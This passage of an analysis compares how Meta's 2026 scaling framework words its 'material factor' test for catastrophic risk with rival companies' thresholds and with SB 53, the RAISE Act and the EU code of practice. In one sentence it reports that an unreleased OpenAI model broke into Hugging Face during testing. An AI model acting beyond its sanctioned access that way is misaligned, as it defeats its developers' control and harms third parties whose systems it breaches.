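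The baseline matters more than either. The model in the worked example was not critical under the 2025 wording, and would probably have been moderate because it added only 1 point of uplift over its rivals. In 2026, it is probably still moderate if Meta measures it against rival models. Compared with a world without AI, the model adds 19 points and is probably high. It could be critical if it poses the same danger before release, for instance through theft.

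A wider test also has less effect if the consequences are milder. Without the automatic pause of 2025, Meta can classify more models as critical with less disruption to itself than before.

### What others have said about the wording

In May 2025, while the first version was in force, the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on biosafety thresholds. The Forum is an industry body that includes Meta, so it is not an independent critic. It found that companies described the help they worried about as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that applying any of these words still required judgement. It warned that this subjectivity could make safety standards hard to compare between companies, and proposed that the industry agree on what counts as significant.

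The Forum grouped Meta's weapons scenarios with other companies' thresholds, without singling out "uniquely enable". It treated them all as slight variations on one test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. This test is much closer to Meta's 2025 standard for high than to its standard for critical. The Forum also noted that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as lack of access to a laboratory. This supports a test based on whole scenarios, like Meta's, over one based on knowledge.

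Meta has partly conceded the point about vagueness, noting in the 2026 glossary that companies and regulators have not agreed on some of the terms and that it may revise its definitions. In the framework, Meta also describes its first tests as "sensitive detectors for potential risk" that can work even when the exact threshold is hard to define. That is a reasonable defence of the screening tests, which only have to find models that need a closer look, but it is less convincing for the final rating, where the officers have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

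As of mid-October 2026, no evaluator, safety-rating body, academic researcher or news outlet seems to have published detailed criticism of the 2026 phrase "a material factor". The press has reported ratings under the standard without examining the standard itself. For example, Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports from the model card that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder, without safeguards, reached the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse, and that Meta judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower.

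The April wording may already be out of date. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. No text under the new name had appeared by mid-October, so the name could refer to the same document or to a third version with a different causal test. The ratings for Muse Wonder still use the terms "high" and "moderate or lower", which suggests Meta has kept at least part of the old structure.

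## How other companies and laws word the test

Most of Meta's competitors also use an adjective to set their thresholds. They differ more in other details, such as which tools they compare the model with and whom it would have to help. Their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare, because nearly every large developer has one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the company's own safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties, and keeps that policy's wording on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table uses version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quoted in December 2025. Amazon's wording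 comes from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of May 2025.

| Company and threshold | How large an effect? | Compared with what? | For whom? | What must the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Hold back deployment until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
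| Anthropic, known weapons | The ability to "significantly help" people make or obtain weapons and deploy them | No baseline in the threshold | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Maintain or improve its existing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Actors with low to medium resources | Apply mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
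| Microsoft, high | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a weapon | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | People with a science education for known weapons, and PhD-level experts for novel ones | Reduce the risk to medium or low before deployment, and pause work if it cannot |
| Amazon, critical | "Material uplift" that lets someone reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools | People who are not experts in the subject | Apply safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment |

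xAI is harder to compare on wording. According to METR, xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A benchmark score is easier to check than an adjective, but someone still has to decide which score would mean that a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

These companies' tests differ more in the baseline they compare a model with than in the adjective they use. In the worked example above, the model under test was only slightly more helpful to an untrained group than its rivals. Under Google DeepMind's baseline, it would still add the full 19 points. The result would be roughly the same under OpenAI's baseline, since no comparable model existed in 2021. Microsoft counts open-weight models among existing tools, so if one of the rivals is open-weight, the model would add only 1 point. Under Amazon's baseline, the result depends on whether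 "publicly available" tools include other companies' chatbots. In 2025 the Forum grouped Meta with Amazon, as a company that compared its models with the resources available at the time. Under the 2026 wording, Meta could choose either approach.

Google DeepMind has also changed what it measures. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor and substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 refers to additional expected harm, which is usually the probability of an event times the damage it would do. A model that added one percentage point to the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people would increase expected harm by 1,000 deaths. Meta's phrase has no comparable rule for weighing a small probability against a very large harm.

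Microsoft uses "meaningful uplift" for both its high and critical ratings. It separates them mainly by the attacker's skill and the weapon's danger. A model is rated high if it gives a science graduate meaningful help with a known weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Meta's two ratings differ largely in whether the danger arises before release.

### OpenAI's fixed baseline

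OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean that the test compares how well a novice would do with the model and without it. OpenAI defines the case without the model as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

This excludes newer rival models from the comparison, a point that "a material factor" leaves open. As a result, neither the order of release nor a series of small improvements can hide how much a model helps.

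The drawback is the inflexibility that the Forum warned about. Once nearly every model beats the tools of 2021 by a wide margin, the threshold will no longer identify the ones that add to the danger. OpenAI has not put a number on "meaningful" either. For AI that speeds up AI research, it compares researchers' work with a 2024 baseline rather than a 2021 one, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes.

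Meta's phrase can cover cases that OpenAI's biological threshold misses. OpenAI's second tier concerns novices and known threats, and its third concerns novel threats or a model that can do all the work itself. A model that greatly helps skilled scientists produce a known agent might not clearly meet either description. One of Meta's 2025 scenarios involved a well-resourced group of highly skilled actors scaling up production of a high-impact biological agent. Meta could find that a model was a material factor in that scenario without asking whether it helped novices.

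OpenAI places a model in the second tier for cyberattacks if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing existing bottlenecks to larger operations. The model could do this by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Meta's text suggests, but does not adopt, a similar reading of "a material factor" as something that removes an obstacle.

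OpenAI and Meta treat uncertainty in much the same way. OpenAI has rated models as above a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out. It also warns that its tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that a model has reached the threshold.

OpenAI may not keep the 2021 baseline. Constantin (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered the Preparedness Framework a poor fit for its newest systems. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

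### Anthropic's test for people with basic training

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, according to the summary *CB Threat Models*. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain such weapons and then deploy them, if the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Meta's definition of "a material factor" does not mention who receives the help, but its scenarios describe these people with labels such as "low or moderate skill". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or maths, which gives testers a clearer idea of whom to recruit for an uplift study.

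But Anthropic has become less precise about the baseline. In the version that the Forum quoted in 2025, it compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no initial expertise. The threshold in version 3.4 omits these details. Like "a material factor", "significantly help" now leaves it unclear whether the comparison includes rival models.

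Meta's phrase is more flexible than Anthropic's wording. It can apply to an expert, a state programme or an AI system acting without a human attacker, whereas Anthropic needs separate thresholds for those cases. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons contains a much stricter causal test.

Anthropic revised that threshold on 26 May 2026. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a novel weapon when the team would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number, and a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model could give such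 teams a lot of assistance without being able to replace a specialist.

Meta and Anthropic therefore moved in opposite directions within two months. Meta used to ask whether a model was indispensable and now asks whether it contributed, while Anthropic's test changed from whether a model assists a team to whether it replaces someone the team would otherwise need. Anthropic still avoids the main weakness of Meta's 2025 test, because it compares the model with scarce human experts and not with other companies' models. If three companies each had a model that could replace those experts, all three models would meet the threshold.

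Anthropic considers rival models at a later stage. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with those models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve the risk report, and so must the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Meta could add a similar step without changing its definition.

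### A causal test with a number

Anthropic comes closest to a numerical test of causation in its threshold for automated AI research. A model can meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other route concerns the pace of progress and has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
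2. It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at twice the rate of progress would bring an 81-fold gain, because it would contain two years' progress.

The number measures the acceleration, but not how much of it AI caused. If automated research explained half of the extra progress and new computing power the rest, Anthropic would still have to decide whether half was substantial. The rule makes that decision easier because the explanation only has to be plausible. Meta's "could substantially contribute" also allows for uncertainty, but Meta has not set a number for the size of the effect.

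In November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Although the rule includes a number, the company based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In a safety report published a day earlier, the company had tentatively concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

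### What follows when a model meets the test

A broad threshold may restrict a company less than a narrow one if the duties it triggers are weaker. In METR's 2025 survey, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI set them for deployment but not for development.

Like Meta, OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its critical level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. But OpenAI reserves that level for capabilities that could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and rates a model that significantly increases an existing threat as only high. Under Meta's framework, a model can be critical if it could substantially contribute to a familiar threat during development.

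In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It will delay development as needed if it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, it may choose to pause but makes no general promise to. Microsoft makes a firmer promise. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

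### The wording in the laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a phrase close to Meta's. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a disaster in one of several listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI repeats the phrase and both figures in its legal document, but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

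SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", but it partly specifies the baseline. As signed in 2025, it excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model behind a chatbot. A textbook therefore counts as an alternative source, but a rival company's chatbot does not. Meta's "net new" test similarly leaves general-purpose AI out of the baseline.

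The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a "substantial factor", a test that the American Law Institute dropped in 2010. Later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53, so its final wording is probably closer to SB 53's "materially contribute".

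The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Its list of systemic risks describes a model as "enabling" chemical or biological attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The code also asks companies to set risk tiers based on what models can do. According to METR, these tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. "A material factor" would not meet that standard by itself, although Meta's 75% rule for cybersecurity comes closer. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

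A legal definition determines which risks a company must report or manage, but what the company has promised to do about a particular model depends on its own threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The developers choose the thresholds themselves. If Meta uses its 2026 framework to meet these requirements, a vague threshold could make a breach hard to prove, because Meta's own officers decide what counts as a substantial contribution.

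Other companies keep the legal definition separate from their own thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and addresses SB 53's definition in other documents. OpenAI uses "materially contribute" to define the risks its legal document covers, but keeps "meaningful counterfactual assistance" as its biological threshold.

The dates are consistent with SB 53 having influenced Meta's new wording. According to TensorFeed, California's governor signed the law on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Meta published its wording about three months later. But Meta gave no reason for the change, and similar language was already common in the industry. Amazon, for example, was using "material uplift" months before SB 53 became law.

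Microsoft revised its framework in response to these laws. Its change log for February 2026 cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, and lists new risk categories and a scope that matches the regulations. But Microsoft kept the "meaningful uplift" wording for weapons that it had used in 2025.
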